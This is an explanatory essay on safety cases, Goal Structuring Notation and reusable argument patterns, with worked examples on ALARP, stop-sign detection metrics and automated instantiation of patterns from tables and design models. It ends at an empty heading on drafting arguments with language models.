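# Argument patterns in safety cases and the requirements they yield for machine learning

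## Safety cases, their notation and machine-learned components

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Standards or regulations require one in several industries, including nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*). When the argument concerns a property other than safety, such as security, engineers call it an assurance case. Much of the reasoning recurs from one system to the next, so engineers have written reusable forms of it, called argument patterns, with blanks to fill in for each system. Researchers have since written patterns for systems with a component that learned its behaviour from data, and they use the claims in those patterns to work out what such a component has to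 be tested for.

### From hazards to a safety case

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm, such as a car driving past a stop sign into a junction. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) sets out the usual order of work. A team identifies the hazards and their causes, estimates the likelihood and consequences of each, and chooses measures to remove or reduce the risk. After that, it writes safety requirements, which state what the system must do, how reliably it must do it, and how it will be tested.

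Paterson and colleagues use stop-sign detection as an example. A missed sign can lead to a collision at the junction, and a false detection can make the car brake needlessly and be hit from behind. They therefore require the component that searches the camera images to detect any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where a sign stands within 80 metres. These figures depend on assumptions about top speed, worst-case braking, the camera's frame rate and how many missed signs would be tolerable by the standard of a careful human driver.

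A car could meet that requirement and still be unsafe, because somebody may have overlooked a hazard or got the braking distance wrong when choosing the 80 metres. Under the guidance in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a safety case must therefore show both that the system meets its safety requirements and that the set of requirements is valid. This means that the set came from thorough analysis and corresponds to the system as built, and that any lower-level requirement is sufficient for the one above it. A record of compliance can't show that these were the right requirements. That takes an argument, which under the Ministry's definition must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given environment. If the same equipment is moved to a different environment, the requirements have to be justified again.

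British industry came to this view partly through accidents. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that the law should set goals and leave the methods open. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. The thinking was that detailed rules cover the hazards their writers knew about, so an operator with an unusual design can follow every rule and still miss a hazard specific to that design. But only a handful of people may read a one-off safety argument, and some of them would like it to succeed, so it may get less scrutiny than a rule book that a whole industry reads and criticises.

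On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless road vehicles, which centre on a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do so with claims, arguments and evidence instead of a fixed list of test procedures, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which is based on the draft. Japan's representative likewise said at a March 2026 session, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The binding version is not yet law. Under a notice that the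 United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

### Reading a small argument

Safety arguments are hard to follow in ordinary prose, so most engineers who want to show an argument's structure draw it. The standard notation is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now maintains it, and the club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements and two kinds of link. These are easiest to learn from an example, and *Safety Case Patterns*, by Kelly and McDermid, gives a deliberately simple one about a control system with a primary and a secondary protection system.

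The box at the top reads "Control System is Safe". It is a goal, which is drawn as a rectangle and contains a claim, a sentence that is either true or false. The two goals beneath it contain the claims that the designers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every identified hazard, and that they developed the software to an integrity level appropriate to the hazards. An integrity level is a grade of rigour in development, with 4 the strictest. Lines with solid arrowheads, called SupportedBy links, run from the top goal to these two. They mean that the lower claims together are enough to establish the upper one.

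Both claims then split into narrower ones. The three hazard claims are that hazard H1 no longer exists, that H2 has a probability below one in a million per year, and that H3 has a probability below one in a thousand per year. The two software claims are that the primary protection system meets level 4 and that the secondary system meets level 2. These claims are supported by solutions, which are drawn as circles and each refer to an item of evidence. The hazard claims rest on formal verification, which is mathematical proof about a design, and on a fault tree analysis, which works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The software claims rest on records of how each protection system was developed.

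The remaining boxes specify what the claims mean. "Identified" hazards are those in a particular functional hazard analysis, "sufficiently" mitigated refers to a particular list of tolerable rates, and the integrity levels come from a particular set of guidelines. The analysis, list and guidelines are contexts. A line with a hollow arrowhead, called an InContextOf link, connects each context to the claim it qualifies. An oval marked J contains a justification, in this case that one in a million was chosen for H2 because it is the limit for catastrophic hazards.

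Kelly and McDermid's example has no strategy and no assumption, but SCSC illustrates both. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes the reasoning between a claim and the claims below it. "Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards" is one, and it could sit directly above the claims about H1, H2 and H3. An assumption, an oval marked A, is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support, for instance that the team has found every credible hazard. Contexts and assumptions hold for the whole branch below the point where they attach, while a justification applies only to its own box. A hollow diamond under a goal marks an undeveloped claim, one that is on the page but has nothing beneath it yet. (Patterns need a few extra symbols for blanks and choices.)

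Drawing the argument like this makes it easier to challenge. SCSC discusses a very similar protection-system example and notes that a reader could reasonably ask whether anybody had shown levels 4 and 2 to be right for the hazards involved. The same question applies to Kelly and McDermid's diagram, where the upper claim includes the words "appropriate to hazards involved" but the two claims under it refer only to the levels. Even flawless development records would leave that part of the claim unsupported. The word "identified" also limits the argument to the hazards that somebody found. GSN does not fix these weaknesses, and SCSC states explicitly that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true.

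### Components that learn from examples

Testers check conventional software against a written specification of what it should do. For example, a valve controller must close the valve when the pressure exceeds a stated limit, and a tester can check whether it does.

Supervised learning, the technique behind most of these components, uses examples in place of a written specification. The developers collect a training set of pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input, such as a camera frame, and each y is its correct label, usually assigned by a person. They assume that some unknown function f gives the correct label for every input, and they look for a function h that approximates it. Training adjusts the parameters of h, which are its internal numbers, to reduce a loss that measures how far its outputs fall from the labels. Nobody could write f down, because one high-definition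 colour frame contains 1920 × 1080 × 3 = 6,220,800 values and there is no usable rule for which combinations of them amount to a stop sign. The developers want h to generalise, which means giving correct outputs on frames that were not in the training set.

So the data take the place of the specification, but they are a poor substitute. According to the National Academies, the data specify the correct functioning of a learned component, but this specification "will always be incomplete" because nobody can collect every possible input. Some of the labels will also be wrong. A model can also fit its examples for a bad reason, like the classifier that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background.

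It is then unclear what a tester should check the component against. The training examples are not enough, because a model can label every one of them correctly and still fail on the next frame. Fresh labelled examples give a useful error rate, but somebody still has to decide which errors matter, how many are tolerable, and whether the examples represent real road conditions. Those decisions have to follow from the hazards, through a safety requirement, and be stated in terms that apply to a trained model. Argument patterns for machine learning are largely an attempt to make each step from hazard to model explicit, so that someone can challenge it.

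### Measuring a detector

An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds, labels the box and attaches a confidence score. To count its mistakes, testers need a rule for when a box is in the right place. The usual rule sets a minimum intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a sign is 40 by 40 pixels and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the minimum is 0.5, the detection counts as correct. If the box were 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU would be 800 / 2,400, or 0.33, and the detection would count as wrong.

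Precision is the share of the detections that are correct. Recall is the share of the real objects that the detector finds. Take a small test set with four real stop signs, on which the detector reports five. Listed from most to least confident, they might come out like this:

| Detection | Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
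| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | no (an advertising board) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | no (a tree) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The detector never finds the fourth sign. Average precision summarises the whole table in one number, the sum of the precision at each correct detection divided by the number of real signs. Here that is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75) / 4, or about 0.69, with the missing sign contributing zero. An older convention, which averages the precision at eleven evenly spaced levels of recall, gives 0.68 for the same detections. Mean average precision is the average of this figure over all the classes of object the detector has to recognise, such as stop signs, give-way signs and speed limits.

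A car, however, has to run with one confidence cut-off. If it ignores everything below 0.8, it makes no false detections but misses two of the four signs. At a cut-off of 0.5, it finds three signs but also brakes for the advertising board. The average precision is 0.69 with either cut-off, so that number alone does not determine how many signs the car will miss.

All of these figures hold only for conditions like those in the test images. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to operate. The National Academies give the example of a driving system meant only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. In a GSN diagram, the ODD appears as context on the top claim, so the whole argument below it applies only to those roads in that weather. A recall of 0.75 on clear afternoons is no evidence about fog, and a detector trained on clear images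 of stop signs will have difficulty with signs in harsh conditions. Keeping the car inside its domain is a separate problem. Satellite positioning can establish that the car is on a freeway, but detecting fog may depend on a camera and another learned component, which will also make errors.

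## What makes an argument structure a reusable pattern

An argument pattern has two parts, an abstract argument structure and a written description of how to use it. The structure is usually a GSN diagram with blanks for the details of a particular system. The description covers the pattern's intent, the motivation for writing it, when and how to apply it, the pitfalls, and the consequences, meaning the work that remains after applying it. Kelly and McDermid (1997), in *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns*, proposed documenting safety arguments in this form because engineers were already reusing them, mostly in an unplanned way.

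### From copying to patterns

Engineers often reused a safety argument by pasting text from an old safety case into a new one. Kelly and McDermid found six faults with this. Probably the most dangerous is that the new system's context may differ from the old one's, so that a critical assumption no longer holds. Copying also leaves no record, so if somebody later finds a flaw in the original, nobody knows which other safety cases contain it. The other four faults have more to do with wasted effort. Engineers overlook old arguments that would have suited them, and project managers can't plan around reuse that happens by chance. Teams needlessly argue the same point in slightly different ways, which makes it harder to claim that the company has a mature process. The company also has nowhere to record what its best engineers have learned about arguing safety, so it loses that knowledge.

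The idea of a reusable pattern came from architecture. In books such as *The Timeless Way of Building* (1979), Christopher Alexander tried to describe what makes some buildings and streets pleasant to live in. Kelly and McDermid illustrate his approach with a courtyard. A courtyard is "living" when people walk through it, anyone sitting there has something to look at, such as a fountain, and an exit on the far side lets in light and a view. It is "dead" when it has three solid walls, a single entrance and nothing to look at. An architect can reuse this idea with a courtyard of any size and any kind of stone, because it consists of a few relationships and the reasons they matter.

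Software engineers then borrowed the idea for program design. *Design Patterns* (Gamma, Helm, Johnson and Vlissides, 1995) documents each pattern under the same thirteen headings, including intent, motivation, applicability, consequences and known uses. Kelly and McDermid combined these headings with GSN.

Patterns don't fix all six faults by themselves. A team still has to record which pattern it used. Otherwise a flaw in the pattern will be as hard to trace as a flaw in a copied paragraph, and it may have spread to more safety cases.

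### Blanks, repetition and choice

Core GSN has no way to express a blank or an instruction such as "repeat this for every hazard". SCSC therefore defines extra symbols for patterns, to use alongside the hollow diamond that marks undeveloped claims.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Words in braces, such as {System X} | A parameter, which the user replaces with the details of one system |
| Small triangle under an element | Uninstantiated: the element still has a parameter to fill in |
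| Triangle and hollow diamond together | The user must fill in the element and then support it |
| Solid ball on a link | Repetition: the branch occurs as many times as the label states |
| Hollow ball on a link | Option: the user may leave the branch out |
| Solid diamond where a link divides | Choice between branches, with a label such as "1 of 3" |

A solid ball without a label means one or more, so an author who wants to allow for none has to write that explicitly. Options and choices are easy to confuse, and earlier versions of the standard did not properly distinguish them, according to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021). A team may omit an optional branch but must develop at least one branch of a choice.

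Kelly and McDermid's functional decomposition pattern is a small example. The top claim is "{System X} is Safe", and the strategy beneath it is to argue that every safety-related function of the system is safe. A context lists those functions, which might come from a functional hazard analysis, and gives their number, n. A link with a solid ball, labelled n, leads to the claim "{Function Y} is safe". For a car with braking, steering and cruise control functions, n is 3 and this claim appears three times. The claim has both the triangle and the hollow diamond because someone must name each function and then argue that it is safe.

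Those three claims are not enough, because they don't cover interactions between functions. Suppose the cruise control speeds the car up whenever it falls below a set speed. When the braking function slows the car for a stop sign, the cruise control tries to restore the speed, even though each function is doing exactly what its own safety argument describes. The pattern therefore includes another claim, either that all the functions are independent, with no interactions, or that their interactions are not hazardous. Whichever form the team chooses needs its own support. This claim is easy to forget because people working from a list of functions tend to write one claim for each, and an interaction doesn't belong to any single function.

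SCSC expects the team to fill in or remove all the pattern symbols before it delivers the final argument. The only exception is a very repetitive argument, which the team may deliver with the blanks still in place and a table of the details that fill them.

### Why a diagram alone is not a pattern

Kelly and McDermid present the functional decomposition diagram without any supporting description and state that such a diagram is not yet a safety case pattern. A user also needs to know what the pattern is for, where it applies and, more importantly for safety, where it doesn't. They warn that engineers without this information may unknowingly use the pattern on projects it does not suit.

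Replacing a system's name with a placeholder in braces makes the old problem of copying slightly worse. In a copied paragraph, the old system's name at least shows that the text was written for something else. Without the name, the reader can't tell where the argument came from or what made it work there. Functional decomposition suits a system whose engineers can list its functions and examine them one at a time. A neural network that steers a car directly from camera images has no obvious list of functions, but someone could still write its name in the braces in the diagram.

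SCSC added a similar rule to the GSN standard only in version 3, in 2021. The standard now lists twelve topics for a pattern's description and leaves the format open. Most of them match the headings from *Design Patterns*. The entry on participants covers the role of each element, and the entry on collaboration covers any connections between elements that the drawing does not show. The entry on applicability should state the assumptions behind the pattern and the contextual information a user needs. The entry on consequences should identify which claims still need support and which assumptions still need to be shown true.

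### The ALARP pattern, branch by branch

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains that the courts considered the meaning of this phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) describes the usual test in British and Australian regulation, under which a risk is tolerable when the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

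Kelly and McDermid document an argument pattern whose top claim is that a system's hazards have been addressed according to the ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) principle. Three claims support it: the system has no intolerable risks, all tolerable risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and the risk from every remaining hazard is negligible.

To see how the branches work, suppose a team applies the pattern to a factory press whose hazard log grades risks from A, the worst, to D. The team follows Kelly and McDermid's suggestion and counts A as intolerable, B and C as tolerable, and D as negligible. The log lists four hazards. The press could close on an operator's hand (A), a hydraulic hose could burst (B), an operator could strain their back while loading metal (C), and the lubricant could irritate someone's skin (D).

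The branch for intolerable risks lets the team argue either that there are none or that it has dealt with them. If the log had no hazards in category A, it would be the only evidence needed. Since it has one, the team must argue that it has eliminated that hazard or reduced its risk to a tolerable or negligible level. Suppose the designers fit a light curtain, which stops the press when a hand enters, and the risk falls to category B. The team must then support the claim that the risk is now tolerable. It must also treat the hazard like any other tolerable one, because a tolerable risk is not necessarily as low as reasonably practicable.

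The pattern has three further claims for each tolerable risk. For the hose, the team would argue that the hazard is necessarily present because of some benefit (the press needs hydraulic pressure to work), that it has taken measures to reduce the risk (such as a shield around the hose), and that reducing it further would be disproportionately expensive. The same three claims apply to the strained back and the crushed hand. Irritated skin falls in the negligible branch, where the team would need to support a single claim with evidence from risk analysis, probably based on how likely the event is.

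The team has now filled in the whole diagram, but eleven claims still lack support: four about the hand, three about the hose, three about the back, and one about the skin. Kelly and McDermid list all these kinds of claim under the pattern's consequences, so a user can see in advance how much work will be left.

To use the pattern, the team must also supply a list of hazards with the level of risk for each, and definitions of "intolerable", "tolerable", "negligible" and "disproportionate". The definitions of the three risk levels usually come from regulators, standards or investigations by safety engineers, and together they must cover every possible risk. If the team had defined only B as tolerable, the strained back in category C would belong to no branch, but the diagram would still look complete. The list and the definitions must also measure risk in compatible ways, since hazards graded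 A to D are hard to sort using definitions stated in deaths per year.

The definition of "disproportionate" determines when the team may stop reducing a risk. Kelly and McDermid warn that without an agreed definition, people may put very different amounts of effort into risks at the same level. The definition also has to be consistent with that of "negligible", because it would make no sense to pay to reduce a risk that already counts as negligible. Where the legal test is gross disproportion, the team has to include that in its definition, because the claim in the pattern refers only to "disproportionate expense".

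Like Kelly and McDermid's control-system argument, the pattern does not include a claim that the list of hazards is complete. Its description also has an error in the instructions for the first branch, which allow a team to rely on the hazard log alone if no "tolerable" risks were ever present. The word should clearly be "intolerable". The entry for examples contains only "TBD".

### Close relatives and borderline cases

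Engineers also reuse documents that resemble patterns, such as copied arguments and whole safety cases. When they copy an argument, they have to find every statement that was true only of the old system, whereas a pattern already has blanks in place of those statements. A whole reusable safety case is much larger than a pattern. Kelly and McDermid did not want to define one, and limited patterns to "elements, themes and structuring concepts" within a safety case. However, *Towards Patterns for a Reference Assurance Case for Autonomous Inspection Robots* (2025) presents patterns as a key technique for building a reference assurance case, a standardised example that developers across an industry can work from.

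A checklist can cover the same topics as a pattern without containing an argument. An engineer could tick "interactions between functions considered" and provide no evidence. In the functional decomposition pattern, the same item is a claim that the interactions are not hazardous. Without evidence for this claim, the argument for the top claim fails.

Kelly and McDermid intended patterns as guidance, not hard and fast rules, so an engineer can adapt a pattern or choose not to use it. A manufacturer must, however, meet a clause in a mandatory standard, whatever argument it uses to show that it has done so. Some patterns exist specifically for arguing that a system complies with a clause.

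A diagram with no applicability conditions is not yet a pattern, however good its argument, because the user can't tell which systems it suits. A section headed "Applicability" doesn't always supply those conditions. Hawkins and Kelly's *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* recommends its high-level pattern whenever a safety case needs a software safety argument, which excludes almost nothing. The pattern still qualifies because the real conditions are elsewhere in its documentation. The diagram includes the assumption that the team has correctly identified all the system's hazards, and the entry on pitfalls warns that the system-level analysis may have missed some of the ways software contributes to them.

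An argument structure that only one system could satisfy is not a pattern. In *Assurance Case Patterns On-line Catalogue*, Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz (2017) found that some published "patterns" were just the arguments from one assurance case, and left them out of their collection. Putting the system's name in braces to mark it as a placeholder does not make the argument reusable if every claim underneath depends on that system's design.

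A pattern can be narrow and still be reusable. An online catalogue run by SCSC includes a pattern for arguing compliance with a single principle, defence in depth, from the safety principles of a naval nuclear programme. Few systems will need it, but it could be used for any system to which the principle applies. Kelly and McDermid expected some patterns to work only within one industry, and others, such as their pattern for software integrity levels, to work across many. A practical test of reusability is whether the pattern's author can name a second, different system that meets the applicability conditions.

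### Catalogues and surveys

Kelly's early catalogue collected solutions from existing safety cases. Hawkins and Kelly describe it as a cross-section of useful arguments for unconnected parts of a safety case, none of them specific to software. Weaver later wrote a catalogue for software in which the patterns connect into one argument. Hawkins and Kelly object that it concentrates on known failure modes and that its rigid structure leaves little room for new technologies. Ye's catalogue covers systems that include off-the-shelf software, and has patterns for arguing that the evidence is adequate for the claim it supports.

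Hawkins and Kelly's catalogue has five linked patterns. With the high-level pattern, a team breaks the claim that the software is acceptably safe into one claim for each hazard, and then one for each way the software could contribute to that hazard. With the second, the team traces each contribution down through the levels of the design. At each level the team normally argues that it has carried over the safety requirements correctly from the level above and has dealt with any new hazardous failures. Each of these two arguments has its own pattern, and the fifth pattern lets the team group requirements to match the design. In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues (2011) tried the patterns in two real-world case studies. Their criteria included whether the patterns were flexible, revealed gaps in assurance, and kept the safety case focused on how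 software contributes to hazards. Hawkins and Kelly report that case studies showed the patterns' benefits, but the people doing the assessing were largely judging their own work.

SCSC's online catalogue collects 24 previously published patterns, including twelve of Weaver's and all five of Hawkins and Kelly's. Some need updating to the current notation, and the summaries are uneven. Those for "Safety Margin" and "Diverse Argument" give the intent in the same words, so a user who read only the summaries would have little basis for choosing between them.

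Nobody has a definitive count of patterns, and the surveys differ in what they counted. In 2016 Luo, Li and van den Brand, in *A Categorization of GSN-based Safety Cases and Patterns*, collected 73 patterns from eight publications. Of the 73, 42 were for arguments about the product, 21 about the process of developing it and 5 about compliance with a standard, while 3 were mixed. Only 2 were for confidence arguments, which give reasons to trust something the main argument relies on, and both concerned evidence. None dealt with confidence in a context or in the step from one claim to another.

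Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz examined 31 sources and kept 45 patterns, after removing duplicates, single-system arguments, ideas without an explicit structure, and patterns too tied to one industry. They also compared how fully the original authors had documented them:

| Documentation in the original source | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Full set of headings from software design patterns | 20 |
| About half of the headings | 5 |
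| Structure and examples of use | 2 |
| Structure only | 18 |

By Kelly and McDermid's definition, the 18 with only a structure are not patterns, and the 2 with examples are doubtful. This is a serious weakness if Gleirscher and Kugele are right that how well people can reuse a pattern depends on how well it is documented. Their survey also found a lack of research on how patterns improve claims about system safety.

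There is some evidence that patterns can help engineers notice omissions. Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz took an existing assurance case for a pump that lets hospital patients control their own pain relief. The case had about 750 elements and did not explicitly use any patterns. When they rebuilt parts of it with patterns from their collection, one pattern required definitions of the pump's intended use and environment, which the original had never explicitly stated. This was a single exercise by the people who had compiled the collection, but the omission mattered because a safety case holds only for a stated use and environment.

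None of the 24 patterns in SCSC's catalogue is specifically about a machine-learned component. More recent work has started to fill that gap. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 92 studies published between 2003 and October 2023 and found new patterns emerging for systems that use machine learning. The number of studies published per year peaked at 12 in 2014 and rose again in 2023 after two quieter years.

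## Turning a pattern into the argument for one system

A team uses an argument pattern by turning it into the argument for one particular system, a step engineers call instantiation. The team fills in parameters, settles choices, expands repetitions and unfolds loops. A person can do all four by hand on a small pattern. *A Formal Basis for Safety Case Patterns* (Denney and Pai, 2013) defines these operations precisely enough for a program to carry them out.

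### Four operations

Denney and Pai's example, the requirements breakdown pattern, needs all four. It came out of their work on a safety case for an unmanned aircraft. The top claim is that some requirement holds. The team can support this claim by breaking the requirement into lower-level requirements, breaking it into requirements allocated to parts of the system, or appealing to one or more verification methods, such as tests. The team can then support each lower-level requirement in the same three ways.

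Suppose the requirement is that a car stops at every stop sign. The team puts those words in place of {requirement}, chooses to break the requirement down, and makes one copy of the next claim for each lower-level requirement, say one for detecting the sign in time and one for braking hard enough. The claim about detection then leads back to the same three options. To unfold this loop, the team places a fresh copy of that part of the pattern under the detection claim and starts again. (Loops were not part of the GSN standard when Denney and Pai wrote, although a few published patterns used them.)

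Filling in a pattern's blanks instantiates a claim, which means making it specific, but the team must still develop the claim by giving it support. "The car detects every stop sign within 80 metres" has no blanks left, so it is fully instantiated but still undeveloped. In the argument for the factory press, eleven claims still lacked support when every box had been filled in. The number of blanks filled is therefore a poor measure of how close a safety case is to being finished.

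### Patterns as labelled graphs

Denney and Pai treat an argument as a graph, written ⟨N, l, t, →⟩, and a pattern as a graph with three extra labels, written ⟨N, l, t, p, m, c, →⟩.

| Symbol | What it records |
|---|---|
| N | The nodes, which are the boxes in the diagram |
| l | The type of each node: goal, strategy, evidence, assumption, justification or context |
| t | The text in each node |
| p | The name and type of the node's parameter, if it has one |
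| m | How many copies a link allows, as a range such as 1..3 |
| c | How many alternatives the user may pick at a choice, also as a range |
| → | The links; in a pattern, one link can lead to several alternative nodes |

An argument must have a single top node, which must be a goal, and its links must not form a loop. Goals may not link directly to other goals, and strategies may not link directly to evidence or to other strategies. These rules are stricter than common practice. Kelly and McDermid's control-system argument, for example, puts claims directly under other claims, so it would need a strategy added at each step to comply.

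Each of the four operations turns a pattern into a slightly more definite one. When there is nothing left to decide, the result is an argument. Denney and Pai define the meaning of a pattern P as the set of all the arguments that a user could reach in this way:

⟦P⟧ = {A | P ⊑ C and E(A) = C}

Here P ⊑ C means that some sequence of operations leads from P to C, and E(A) is the argument A rewritten as a pattern with no decisions left. If a pattern has one blank with two possible values and one "1 of 3" choice, its meaning contains 2 × 3 = 6 arguments. The meaning of the requirements breakdown pattern contains infinitely many, because a team can always break a requirement down further.

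A program needs two further conditions to avoid producing nonsense. One concerns repetition. Some nodes contain a parameter, and Denney and Pai call these data nodes. The rest have fixed text and are boilerplate. If a boilerplate node can occur several times, there must be a data node somewhere below it, with no other repeated boilerplate node between them. Otherwise the copies would be indistinguishable. For example, repeating the claim "the test equipment was calibrated" adds nothing if there is no parameter below it, but is fine if each copy leads to a different calibration record.

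The other condition rules out loops with no exit. A →must B means that every long enough path from node A passes through some node in the set B. A pattern breaks the condition if it has a node A and a set B, not containing A, such that A →must B and every long enough path from any node in B returns to A. This would happen if requirements could be supported only by breaking them into lower-level requirements, since the argument would then never reach evidence. The requirements breakdown pattern is acceptable because verification is an option at every level.

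### From table rows to an argument

Denney and Pai's program takes a pattern and a table of data. Each column corresponds to a data node. Each row produces a fragment of the argument, and its label, the join, specifies where to attach that fragment. This is their example table, slightly simplified:

| Row | Joins at | Lower-level requirements | Allocated requirements | Verification methods | Evidence |
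|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | R1.1, R1.2 | AR1 | VM11, VM12 | VA11, VA12 |
| 2 | VM12 | | | | VA22 |
| 3 | R1.1 | | | VM1.11, VM1.12 | VA1.11, VA1.12 |
| 4 | R1.2 | R1.2.1, R1.2.2 | AR1.2 | | |
| 5 | R1.2.1 | | | VM1.2.1 | VA1.2.1 |
| 6 | AR1.2 | | AR1.21 | VM1.2 | VA1.2 |

Row 1 also contains the top requirement, R1, along with its source and the system it applies to, which become contexts.

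The program starts with row 1 and creates the claim that R1 holds. It then goes through the columns and makes a node for each entry, adding any boilerplate the pattern has between that node and the one above. Row 1 has entries for all three kinds of support, so the argument uses all three. The program indexes each entry so it can match evidence to methods, placing VA11 under VM11 and VA12 under VM12. The pattern has a small claim between each method and its evidence about what the evidence shows, and the program copies this claim for each item.

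Row 2 attaches at VM12 and gives that method a second item of evidence, VA22. Row 3 unfolds the loop by attaching at R1.1, which the program now treats as a requirement in its own right, with two verification methods beneath it. Row 4 breaks R1.2 into three smaller requirements. Row 5 provides a method and evidence for one of these, R1.2.1. Row 6 does the same for AR1.2 and gives it a further allocated requirement, AR1.21.

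The table must comply with the pattern before it can be used to produce the argument. The number of entries must fall within the range the pattern allows, and nobody may fill in a lower blank while leaving one above it empty. For instance, a row can't supply evidence for a test that appears nowhere in the argument. A row's join must also appear as an entry in an earlier row.

Three claims in the finished argument, AR1, R1.2.2 and AR1.21, have nothing under them because no row attaches to them. The paper's definitions leave out the hollow diamond that marks undeveloped claims, so the formal output doesn't flag these three. Blanks without data are even harder to spot, because the program omits those nodes. Denney and Pai mention that a program could instead keep the nodes and mark them as unfinished. This seems clearly better for a safety case, since a reviewer may never think to ask about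 a node that was left out.

### A well-formed argument with a false entry

Denney and Pai state, without proof, that their program is correct: if the pattern P satisfies the conditions on repetition and loops, and the table τ complies with P, then instantiate(P, τ) ∈ ⟦P⟧. That is, the output is one of the arguments that the pattern allows.

That guarantee covers only the argument's form. Suppose R1 is the requirement that the car stops before the line at every stop sign, VM11 is a track test, and VA11 is "track test report 14", which records that the car ran over the line in 6 of 50 attempts. The report still meets the table's requirements, because it is the right type of entry for its column. The entry counts are also right, and there are no gaps. The program therefore produces a well-formed argument that uses report 14 to support the claim that the car always stops before the line, even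 though the report shows that it doesn't.

A team could make the type stricter, for example by accepting only reports that somebody has marked as passed for the current software version. This would catch report 14 if the mark is correct. However strict the type, someone still has to decide whether the test was fair and whether 50 attempts were enough. The program also cannot detect that a requirement is missing from the table, such as one about signs hidden by trees.

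Denney and Pai expect automation to free reviewers for this sort of work. They also suggest that reviewers could look for fallacies in the short abstract pattern instead of the much longer argument produced from it. This makes sense for flaws in the reasoning, which a reviewer would then need to find only once. But entries such as report 14 do not appear in the pattern, so somebody also has to check the entries for every system.

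### Drawing the entries from design models

In Denney and Pai's method, someone still has to put together the table and may copy a name wrongly or miss a component. Hawkins, Habli and colleagues (2015), in *Weaving an Assurance Case from Design*, avoid the table by taking the entries directly from the engineers' models of the system. They complain that many real safety arguments are "cartoon arguments", which follow a familiar high-level pattern but contain too little detail about the system.

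Their method uses a "weaving model", which connects each blank in the pattern to a kind of element in the design. For example, it might connect {trusted software component} to every component the design lists as trusted. A program then finds each blank, looks up the kind of element connected to it, and copies the details from the design. For a repeated claim, the program makes one copy for each matching element. The design has to be in a machine-readable format with an explicit description of the kinds of element it can contain, but different models can use different formats.

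The worked example is a controller that encrypts messages passing from a private "red" network to a public "black" one. The black network must be able to read each message's header to deliver it, but the content must never leave unencrypted. Of the four software components, one handles the red side and one the black side, and neither needs to be trusted. The other two are trusted. The crypto component must encrypt everything it sends out, and the bypass component must let through only valid headers. The pattern's top claim is that the system enforces its security policy. Below it are a claim that each trusted component enforces its own local policy and a claim that the components are safe in combination. The program makes two copies of the component claim, one for crypto and one for bypass.

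If the design lacks information that part of the argument needs, that part stays marked as uninstantiated or undeveloped, and an analyst can investigate. Denney and Pai's program would drop that part without warning.

Design models change throughout a project, and Hawkins and colleagues hoped that their method would let the safety case change along with them. If the engineers add a third trusted component that logs traffic and the team runs the program again, it will produce a third claim with nothing yet to support it, so the team can see that evidence is missing. If the engineers instead rewrite the crypto component and keep its name, the new argument will have the same wording as the old one, and the old test results may still be attached to it, even though they are for code that no longer exists. To catch this, the links would have to record which version each test was for. The team would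 also have to carry over any parts of the argument it had written by hand.

Errors in the design also carry over into the argument. If someone forgot to list the bypass component as trusted, the program would make only one component claim, and the argument would leave out the component most likely to leak a message. Hawkins and colleagues used this one example to test only whether the method could work. They left larger industrial systems for later and did not test the method on a changing design.

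Keeping a safety case up to date is still hard. *OntoGSN* (2025), from the fortiss research institute in Munich, warns that the effort puts developers off or leads to badly maintained cases that "instill false confidence". The paper describes a database version of GSN that software can query and update automatically.

### Drafting arguments with language models

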